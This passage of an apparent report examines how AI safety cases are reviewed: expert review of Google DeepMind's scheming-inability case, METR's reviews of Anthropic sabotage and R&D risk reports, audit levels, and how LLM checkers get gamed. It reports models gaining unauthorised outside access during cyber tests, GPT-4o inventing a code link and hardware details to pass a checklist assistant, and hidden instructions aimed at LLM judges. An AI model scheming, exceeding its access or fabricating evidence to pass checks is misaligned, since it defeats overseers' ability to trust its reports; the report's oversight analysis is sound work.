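The reviews were detailed but only moderately useful. They were most useful on well-formedness, the stage that least needs a language model. On expressive sufficiency, many of the models' criticisms concerned documents that the case mentioned but the researchers hadn't been able to supply, so an engineer who had those documents would learn nothing from them.

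At the criticism stage, DeepSeek-R1 generated an objection that two claims in the Baidu case relied on the same testing logs, which might not support both claims if they didn't cover both design and operation. The objection is reasonable, but a similar one could apply to almost any shared evidence, and only someone with the logs could resolve it.

Two researchers agreed on rating guidelines after trying them on a sample, but only one of them rated the full set of 960 reviews, so it is unknown how closely a second person's ratings would have matched. The study also had no agreed list of the real faults in each case, known as a ground truth. AIReg-Bench, the test of legal compliance grading, at least had three human grades for each excerpt. Yu and colleagues could have made a partial list of faults by using a parser, a program that reads the tree's structure, to find duplicates and unsupported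 goals. They could then have reported what share of these each model found. Experts would have had to find or plant the deeper faults.

The cases were public, so the models' training data may have included some of them. Current models are much stronger and would probably miss fewer duplicates, but better scores on duplicates would be little evidence that a model can recognise a bad argument.

### Asking for objections instead of grades

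A language model can also suggest defeaters and leave engineers to decide which ones matter. Viger (2025) argues in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* that this use is relatively safe because a mistaken suggestion creates false doubt rather than false confidence. The suggestion wastes an engineer's time but doesn't make a dangerous system look safe.

*CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could find defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) that people had already written. It used 103 from a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams, and 20 from a case about a drone's battery. The model received one claim at a time and no other information about either system. It fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17, or about 14%. Two researchers judged the matches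 separately and agreed closely (kappa 0.81).

GPT-3.5 tended to miss defeaters directed at unstated assumptions. One claim about the collider depended on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this issue. This weakness is worrying because a similar assumption for Osprey-2 would be that the biology test measures the right skill.

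When the researchers asked for more defeaters for the drone battery, the model produced five plausible ones that the human list lacked. One was that the drone might use extra power dodging birds, which do attack drones. It also made far-fetched suggestions, such as budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz didn't report how many of its suggestions were useless, so the study doesn't show how much reading the model would create.

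In one of Viger's studies, reviewers assessed 171 generated defeaters for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. They judged about 52% to be specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% to be beyond repair. In another, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from the practitioners and about 30% only from the model.

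Reviewers can disagree about how good a defeater is. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed two reviewers' ratings of the same 171 defeaters and found kappas from −0.02 to 0.44. For the cruise control system, the reviewers gave the "why" part the same rating in 42 of 75 defeaters (56%), when about 57% would be expected by chance.

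Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier, software that sorts items into categories, to rate defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means that a classifier finds every item in a category and includes no others. The classifier learned from human ratings, so it can apply the raters' judgments more consistently than a person would, but it can't show that those judgments were right. Rohlinger and colleagues nevertheless present the method as more objective than human review.

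Engineers who reject two thirds of a model's suggestions also need to record why, or later reviewers can't tell a considered rejection from a careless one. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for these records. Its 16 criteria include who or what raised the defeater, which part of the system it affects, the reason for accepting or dismissing it, and the risk that remains after any fix. Software could easily check that an engineer had filled in the form. Gohar and colleagues have tried the form on two systems but haven't tested it with users.

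### Better than a checklist?

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a review for NASA, found 14 works that proposed using language models to write assurance arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into logic. Only eight described a study of how well this worked, and Graydon and Lehman concluded that none had shown that it did.

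Some of the studies tested a model's knowledge of notation, such as how many elements a goal structure has. The answers are in online manuals, and knowing them doesn't make anyone a good reviewer. Other studies, like the one on the collider, checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating text they had seen. The examples were also small and academic, and lacked much of what a real safety case contains.

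They also question what defeaters add. Many published examples, such as a power failure, are things that an ordinary hazard analysis should already find. So are the five new defeaters for the drone battery, which include a failed component that drains power and an emergency that prolongs the flight. These are useful if the engineers missed them, but they describe what might happen to the drone rather than a flaw in the argument's reasoning.

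Graydon and Lehman reject the usual reassurance that a human will supervise the model. Supervising is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument, and nobody has measured how well people do it in this setting. Engineers might think less carefully once a model has given them a plausible list. This weakens Viger's point about false doubt, because an engineer who assumes the list is complete can gain false confidence even if every item on it is reasonable.

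Graydon and Lehman describe language models as repeating patterns without understanding principles, which is now a poor guide to what the models can do. Their objection to the evidence doesn't depend on that description, because a stronger model still needs to be tested on realistic cases it hasn't seen. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, expects that engineers who now have to justify using AI will eventually have to justify not using it.

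Graydon and Lehman also ask what the models should be compared with. If a model has learned common kinds of defeater from its training data, someone could write those down as a checklist for engineers. A fair experiment would plant known faults in a full-sized safety case and compare engineers using a language model with engineers using the checklist, counting the faults each group found and the hours it took.

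## What do expert reviewers of a safety case find, and what does it take?

Six reviewers spent about four person-months examining a safety case for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found faults in its layout, but the more serious faults were in its premises and evidence. They worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports with much more access and learned of errors that nobody could have found in the published text.

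### The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind published the case in 2025. It is about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. In simplified form, it argues:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both "top human-level stealth" and basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
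3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it were misaligned.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion holds if the premises are true. Google DeepMind supported premise 1 with published research and its own threat analysis, and premise 2 with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, each reviewer gave about a day a week for three months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, the method behind the ArduCopter case. A reviewer who follows it tries to establish whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. The work went roughly as follows:

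1. Each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody was swayed by the others.
2. The team examined the scope of the case and checked its structure and logic.
3. They drew up their own description of the system and of how it could cause harm.
4. Two reviewers searched every step of the argument for defeaters. Each took one branch and then criticised the other's work.
5. They weighed how strongly the evidence supported each claim.
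6. They wrote three counter-cases, which are arguments that the safety case fails to establish its conclusion.

The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, because safety case writers tend to look for evidence in their case's favour. The reviewers' counter-cases don't predict that Gemini will cause harm. Robin Bloomfield, who developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby, helped to design the review, so the team's good opinion of the method isn't independent.

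### From missing definitions to weak evidence

The case uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) notation, in which an argument should connect each claim to its evidence by explaining why the evidence supports it. Google DeepMind instead attached evidence directly to claims. Feakins and colleagues found the same mistake in another AI safety case, on cyberattacks. CAE guidance also discourages arguments of the form "the model lacks A or lacks B". The reviewers thought a model with only one of the two abilities might still cause harm, so they wanted Google DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both.

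The headline claim is broader than the argument for it. The claim in the diagram is that the model "could not" cause severe harm, but the abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" and the text mostly discusses harm through scheming.

The case also does not define "severe harm". In another paper, Google DeepMind left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers had to define the term themselves, as a single incident with more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

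The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case was about the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and safeguards. "Internal deployment" could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers described the system as having 11 components, and Google DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

Some of the cited sources provide less support than the safety case needs. Google DeepMind cited two works as expert consensus that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm, but one of them also discusses failures that don't require it. In the diagram, the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm" is backed by "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees.

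The reviewers answered that claim with two software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The CrowdStrike example counts against the claim as written. Google DeepMind could reply that it meant deliberate harm, but then it would have to narrow the claim. The Knight Capital loss is less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, an error that a simple consistency check would have caught.

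To weigh the test results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

strength of evidence = probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if the claim is false

For example, a safety case might claim that Osprey-2, the invented chat model, can't help anyone make a biological weapon. A model without the relevant knowledge might have a 90% chance of scoring below 20% on the misuse test. If a knowledgeable model has only a 10% chance of scoring that low, the ratio of the two chances is 9, and a low score is strong evidence for the claim. But if knowledgeable models often refuse to answer, their chance might be 60%. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the same score would be weak evidence.

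The reviewers gave their verdicts in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities being tested in real use. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests were variations on one task, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the conclusion.

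Because more tests of the same kind wouldn't be enough, the reviewers wanted other evidence too, such as how the company controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release. They said that in other industries, a safety case for a system that could cause severe harm typically has to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

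The team didn't test any checking software, so the last column below is an estimate based on how such tools have performed elsewhere.

| Finding | Check | Could software find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence attached directly to claims | Presence | Yes, with a fixed rule |
| No definition of "severe harm" | Presence | Yes, if a language model has a list of terms to look for |
| No description of the system or its setting | Presence, fulfilment | Probably, but an expert must judge how much detail is enough |
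| Headline claim broader than the text | Consistency | Probably, with a language model |
| Sources that support weaker claims | Consistency | Possibly, if a language model has the full sources |
| Past failures that contradict a premise | Truth | A language model could suggest examples, but an expert must judge whether they apply |
| Tests that only weakly support the conclusion | Sufficiency | Software could group similar tests, but not settle how much they prove |

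A tool that found the four faults in the first four rows would have saved the reviewers some work. But Google DeepMind could then have fixed all four by rewriting the document, without strengthening the evidence.

### Three months for one round

Between them, the reviewers noticed many of the problems on first reading, and those with more experience noticed more. They spent much of the remaining time reconstructing material that Google DeepMind hadn't published, such as a description of the system and an assessment of how serious a failure would be. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material.

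Google DeepMind limited the case to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over four months. A three-month review would take up most of that period, and this review was published almost a year after the case. The argument also relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and a developer is likely to improve some of them during such a gap, because planning and awareness of context make a model more useful.

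Google DeepMind had already raised about half of the roughly 20 defeaters on the reviewers' list. It had said the case would still hold in the near future, but hadn't estimated the remaining risk or explained why that risk was acceptable. An expert reviewer may therefore add more by insisting on answers to known objections than by thinking of new ones.

The review has its own weaknesses. The team judged the case by the standards for a release decision, though they couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They acknowledged not exploring some points, such as whether the model was inclined to scheme at all. They also described the case's gaps as typical of the field and praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument.

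Google DeepMind clarified the intended headline claim before the project began. As the reviewers understood it, the company had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. Google DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published paper doesn't include a response to the findings.

### What METR learned from the inside

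Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, with a main conclusion, supporting claims and evidence. METR's first review of them was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which Anthropic shared unredacted drafts.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR received the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. METR had a draft ready in two weeks.

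METR agreed with the conclusion but disputed much of the reasoning. It thought Anthropic relied too heavily on artificial test scenarios without investigating how often the model recognised them as tests. It also found very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself.

Anthropic privately told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out suspicious tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. Checking the published text could not have exposed the error, because the reported score was consistent with the surrounding text.

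Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones but kept its main disagreements. METR (2026) recommends on its website that readers use its review of the original version, which includes the objections that Anthropic later answered.

A later review concerned the risk that Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the company's threshold, which was roughly that it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees had at first given answers suggesting that the model might meet the threshold, and Anthropic had followed up with them.

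In its March review, METR wrote that all five had then changed their answers. But Anthropic later gave METR more detail, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that one of the five had never directly answered the question. So METR repeated the mistake in March even though it was criticising the survey. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

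The survey questions, which METR saw only in private, had another problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have given the same answer.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but judged that the evidence in the report was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use. A reviewer who had to approve the model before release would not have had the evidence from public use.

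### More access, more redactions

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with much more information for one than for the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR also had extensive internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

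METR published its evidence on automated research separately, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence. Much of the redacted evidence was also hard to interpret because it had several plausible readings.

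| Subject of the review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, draft of internal review, answers to questions | Could veto or redact. METR reworded one minor point. |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Internal supplement, survey questions, material from the sabotage review | Could veto or redact. It redacted nothing. |
| Misalignment, August report | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact. It redacted nothing. |
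| Automated research, August report | Private version of the report, extensive internal data | Could redact. It removed most of the key evidence from the separate assessment. |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer may soften a criticism to be sure of publishing it. METR said it wanted to move towards terms that only allow redactions.

### When a model checks the company's records

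A developer could avoid some of these confidentiality problems by having its own model compare a system card with the company's internal records. Anthropic did something similar in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". But a model that reviews an assessment of its own family of models may share their blind spots. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important checks, such as scans of its training tasks, and have people verify the results.

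Anthropic has also used AI agents to search its records when preparing a public disclosure about security incidents, and this case is better evidence of what such a check can miss. In July 2026, the company announced that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

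Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the agents' search had missed a set of transcripts. Employees discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and no others as serious.

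Finding the known incidents again is a useful test of the wider search, but four cases are too few to show how often it would miss one. The July announcement was incomplete because the search had left out some of the relevant records. A model checking a system card could likewise miss an unreported test if its records were incomplete, so someone would have to verify that it had the company's full record of test runs.

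### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit can justify. It calls for outside auditors to verify companies' safety and security claims, and to assess their practices against regulations, industry best practice and the companies' own policies. An audit would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

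| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with considerable reliance on information from the company | Recommended for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
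| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access would grow with the level and scope of the audit. It could include the inner workings of models, training processes, records of decisions and of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

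Documents alone can't support the higher levels because the company chooses what to write. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Private documents help, but the company wrote those too. METR wouldn't have learned from Anthropic's internal risk report that one employee never answered the survey question. To rule out deception, an auditor needs evidence the company couldn't have selected or altered, such as tests the auditor runs and logs the auditor can search.

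Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations such as METR that assess AI companies, and would benefit from more demand for audits. The comparison with financial auditing is still reasonable, because investors don't accept a company's accounts without an independent check.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Developers under commercial pressure won't want to wait three months for a review, and fast-moving ones could release another model before it is finished. METR's two-week draft shows that a review can be much quicker if the developer answers questions. Brundage and colleagues propose automating audit procedures where possible, and combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with continuous monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour. Each finding would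 come with the assumptions it depends on and would expire when one of them no longer held.

Companies also have good reasons for secrecy, since a full description of a model's safeguards could help an attacker and training methods are valuable to competitors. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise what the auditors can't see, though the auditors would have to trust the model that wrote the summary. The reviewers of the Gemini case wanted developers to at least disclose that they had withheld evidence and explain its role in the argument, as METR did for Anthropic's redactions.

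Finding enough qualified reviewers may be the hardest problem. A reviewer needs to understand both AI and safety engineering, and even the Gemini team included people who were new to safety cases. The field already has some capacity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside the companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Brundage and colleagues recommend formal accreditation, and partnerships between auditing organisations that lack some of the necessary skills.

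Rapid growth in auditing could lower standards, especially if companies pay their auditors and can choose the most lenient. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would require people to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies. They would also explore other ways to pay for audits, and they want a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, which leaves just over a year to find and train enough people.

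## Does automated checking reward form over substance?

Qualified auditors are scarce, so developers and regulators will probably rely on software for much of the checking. Once a document needs a certain score to pass, its author has a reason to raise the score with the least effort. Suppose a checker marks down Osprey-2's model card because it describes the biology test too briefly. The developer could run a better test, which might take weeks, or spend an hour writing a fuller account of the test it already ran. It could also ask a language model to make the paragraph sound more thorough, which takes a minute and adds no information. If all three would pass, a busy company has little reason to run the better test.

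How much harm this does depends on the criterion. The easiest honest way to satisfy "state the number of questions" is to give the number, so an author who cares only about the score still improves the card. But the easiest way to satisfy "describe the testing adequately" may be to improve only the wording. Tests of the running system have a similar weakness. Paul and Nandy accept that their chatbot test will miss any bias that its eight features don't measure. A company could adjust its chatbot until those features matched across groups of users and leave every other difference in place.

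### Ten attempts at one document

In a hypothetical example, a deficient document has a 10% chance of passing an automated check, and the developer rewords it after each failure without fixing the deficiencies. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At PASTA's price of about $3 a check, ten attempts would cost about $30.

Real attempts aren't independent, because they share the same underlying document and usually the same checker. One document may have a fault so obvious that the checker catches it every time, while another has a fault that the checker never recognises. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) models a related problem, which is that several LLM judges voting together help less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. The same model works for resubmission. Each document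 has its own chance of passing, q, which varies around the average p:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same document. If ρ is 0, every deficient document has the same 10% chance of passing on each attempt. If ρ is 1, 10% of deficient documents always pass and the rest always fail.

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance of a pass within 3 attempts | Within 10 attempts |
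|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 26% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the model, the developer rewords at random. A developer who gets feedback can revise each new version to fix what the checker last flagged, which could push the chance of success above 65%. A regulator therefore can't work out the risk from the checker's error rate on single submissions, and would have to let people try to beat the checker.

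Developers could get around a three-attempt limit by rehearsing on their own copy of the checker, or on a similar model, and submitting only the version that scores best. Keeping the official prompt secret would make rehearsal less reliable, but developers could fairly object to failing a test they can't inspect. A strict limit also hurts honest authors who use the feedback to find missing facts. It might be better to allow corrections but keep every version, and to send a document to a human reviewer if its grade rises without any new evidence.

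### The NeurIPS checklist assistant

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) studied both the benefits of a checker and how easily authors could game it. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, requires authors to answer 15 questions about their paper, such as whether it reports error bars, and to justify each answer briefly. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4 that compared each answer with the paper and marked it as fine or in need of improvement. Volunteers made 234 submissions to the assistant, covering 184 papers, and only the authors saw the results.

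Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. They had expected more from it. Among 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. The assistant had flagged at least 8 of the 15 questions for improvement in every submission.

Many of the planned changes were to the checklist. Fourteen authors said they would improve their justifications, while six said they would add details about experiments, data or computing to the paper. When authors changed a justification in their resubmission, they more than doubled its length over half the time. Longer justifications can help reviewers find the right page but don't improve the research.

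The resubmissions also give some idea of how often repeated verdicts agree. When authors changed neither an answer nor its justification, the verdict stayed the same 81% of the time, improved 7% of the time and got worse 12% of the time. The verdicts that changed did so either because the model was inconsistent or because the authors had revised the paper. When authors changed the justification, the verdict improved 13% of the time and got worse 5% of the time.

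To test whether the assistant could be gamed, Goldberg and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the justifications in response to the assistant's feedback, without changing the papers. GPT-4o had three attempts, the same as the human authors, and kept its highest-scoring version of each justification. The researchers then ran the chosen versions through the assistant several more times to reduce the effect of any one lucky verdict. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

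Some of this improvement may have been legitimate, because a clearer justification deserves a better grade. But GPT-4o also invented a web address for the code and a hardware description that was in neither the paper nor the original justification, and the assistant gave both full marks.

Simple checks could have caught both. A program can test whether a link leads to any code, and a language model can search the paper for any mention of the hardware. A rule that every claim must link to evidence would make fabrication harder, since Osprey-2's developer would have to forge a test log in addition to making the false claim. Investigators would also have a specific record to examine.

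### Confident wording, padding and hidden instructions

Models newer than GPT-4 are still sensitive to style. Much of the recent evidence comes from peer review, where a model grades a long technical document much as it might grade a system card. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR, another AI conference, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each in two styles, one more confident and one more hesitant. Six language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then reviewed the versions separately and consistently favoured the confident ones. Rewriting the papers to resemble the English of native or non-native speakers had a much smaller effect.

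The result may be largely a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The hesitant rewrites also scored somewhat lower on an automatic test of whether they preserved the facts, so their content may also have changed.

Penalising hesitation would be especially harmful in safety documents. A checker that rewards confidence could have given Anthropic a better grade for leaving out its doubts about the DNA design test. NeurIPS tells its human reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and a toolmaker could give an LLM judge the same instruction. That may not be enough, since the effects persisted when Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried different review prompts.

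Padding can also raise a grade. On one benchmark in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a measure of bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for a small model to about 0.13 for much stronger ones, so better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction designed for one family may not suit another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 kinds of bias and found that most were strongly affected by several.

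Some language-model judges are so lenient that authors hardly need to game them. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave an average score of 3.4 to papers that clearly deserved rejection and 6.8 to those that clearly deserved acceptance. Two open-weight models, reading only the text, gave every group of papers an average between 7.0 and 7.2. With a pass mark of 6, they would have passed the average paper in every group.

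Authors can also embed instructions to the judge model that a human reader might not notice. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that general instructions of this kind raised scores modestly, and that their position in the document mattered. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the effect varied between reviewing systems. Software can search for hidden text before the judge reads the document. Unlike confident prose, an instruction to the judge is also good evidence that somebody meant to cheat, so a regulator could reasonably reject the document outright.

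### When one model writes and another grades

Language models can both write and grade these documents. *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) introduced a collection of 4,829 human-written model cards and CardGen, which drafts cards from research papers and code repositories. *MetaGAI* later tested ten newer models on writing cards from research papers alone. Three other language models graded the cards from 1 to 5.

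GPT-5 Mini filled in only 22% of the fields in the reference model cards, yet its cards received an average grade of 4.28, the second highest. The judges graded the fields it had written, so leaving out the rest did little to lower its grade. Across the ten models, the cards covered more than 70% of the expected material on subjects such as model details, but less than 50% on ethical considerations. A presence check would catch the gaps, but it would also reward filling them with plausible text, which somebody would have to check against a source.

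The model that wrote the highest-graded cards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had also selected the source passages for the reference cards, and one of the three judges was a larger Qwen model. Both facts may have raised its grades. But another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, averaged only 3.60 for its model cards, so a judge's bias toward Qwen models can't explain the whole result.

The three LLM judges also differed in how well they detected improvements. On a sample of 100 cards, two human annotators rated versions edited by a second language model at least 0.6 points higher than the unedited drafts, but one LLM judge rated all the versions within about 0.1 points of each other. Averaging the three judges' grades hides this difference. *MetaGAI* recommends treating generated cards as drafts for people to review.

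Other studies have looked for a general preference for machine-written text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that LLM reviewers scored papers written by language models higher than matched papers by people. The researchers took the 15 pairs with the widest gap and asked two people to judge each pair. These judges preferred the human paper 57% of the time and the machine-written one 33% of the time. Because these were extreme cases, the result shows that LLM reviewers can be wrong but not how often they are.

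A model may favour its own writing because that writing is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies couldn't distinguish this from bias. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) avoided the problem by giving judges text written by the paper's own author and changing only the filename. Some bias remained, though it was weaker and had no clear direction. Removing filenames and other labels before grading would be an easy precaution.

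Machine-written documents may also contain fewer of the accidental contradictions that reveal an author's carelessness. When Marino and colleagues used a model to write documentation for AIReg-Bench, they instructed it to make the text internally consistent. Osprey-2's developer could give the same instruction, and the model might change the other figures to fit the wrong score of 12%.

Some tools also derive the requirements from the documentation. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) evaluated TERE4AI, which uses a system's documentation to work out its risk level under the AI Act and write tailored requirements with references to the law. Five AI ethics experts and a judge model assessed its output for two open-source systems. The study does not claim that the tool establishes legal compliance. If a developer's model leaves a high-risk use out of the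 documentation, TERE4AI cannot derive the requirements for that use, and an LLM judge that grades the documentation against the requirements it did derive may find nothing missing.

### The Nimrod safety case

People can produce paperwork that satisfies a procedure without software. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed and ignited on a hot duct. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

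The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod had one. According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, three organisations failed in turn:

1. BAE Systems did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.
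2. The ministry's Nimrod team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and signed off the work. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and wrongly rated the fire hazard "Tolerable".
3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he adds that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in writing the safety case, and that few of them knew it existed. He calls the result "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues now apply to AI.

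A short program that counted the "Open" hazards would have done better than all three organisations in 2004. But once the ministry's team had rated the fire hazard "Tolerable", the same program would not have flagged that entry. Recognising the mistake required someone who knew that fuel could reach a pipe at 400 degrees in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression.

Links to evidence wouldn't have solved this either. Haddon-Cave repeats Tim Kelly's warning about diagrams that cite the hazard log to show that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, when the log's contents are less straightforward. A program can confirm that the link works, but somebody has to read the log to check whether it supports the claim.

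Haddon-Cave's Nimrod Review found that audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process instead of the substance. The British military's later manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, calls for independent assurance by people free from pressure that is commercial or comes from colleagues or superiors. It also gives reviewers open questions to ask. The inspectors' guide from ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes the shortcomings that the Nimrod Review identified.

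An AI regulator could go further by making unannounced deep checks, in which experts compare one or two claims from a few documents that passed the software with the developer's records. If the regulator chose 10% of documents at random, a developer that published four a year would have a 34% chance of at least one check within a year and a 72% chance within three. The developer shouldn't know in advance which claims the experts will examine, or it could prepare only those. These checks would take far less expert time than a full audit of every document, though they would miss most individual faults.

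A deep check deters a company only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the money saved. Suppose a proper biology test costs $300,000. If the chance of a check is 10% and the fine is $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53, the expected fine for inventing the result is $100,000, so a company that cared only about these sums would invent it. Damage to the company's reputation would raise the expected penalty. A regulator could also raise it by checking more often or, if the legislature agreed, imposing larger fines.

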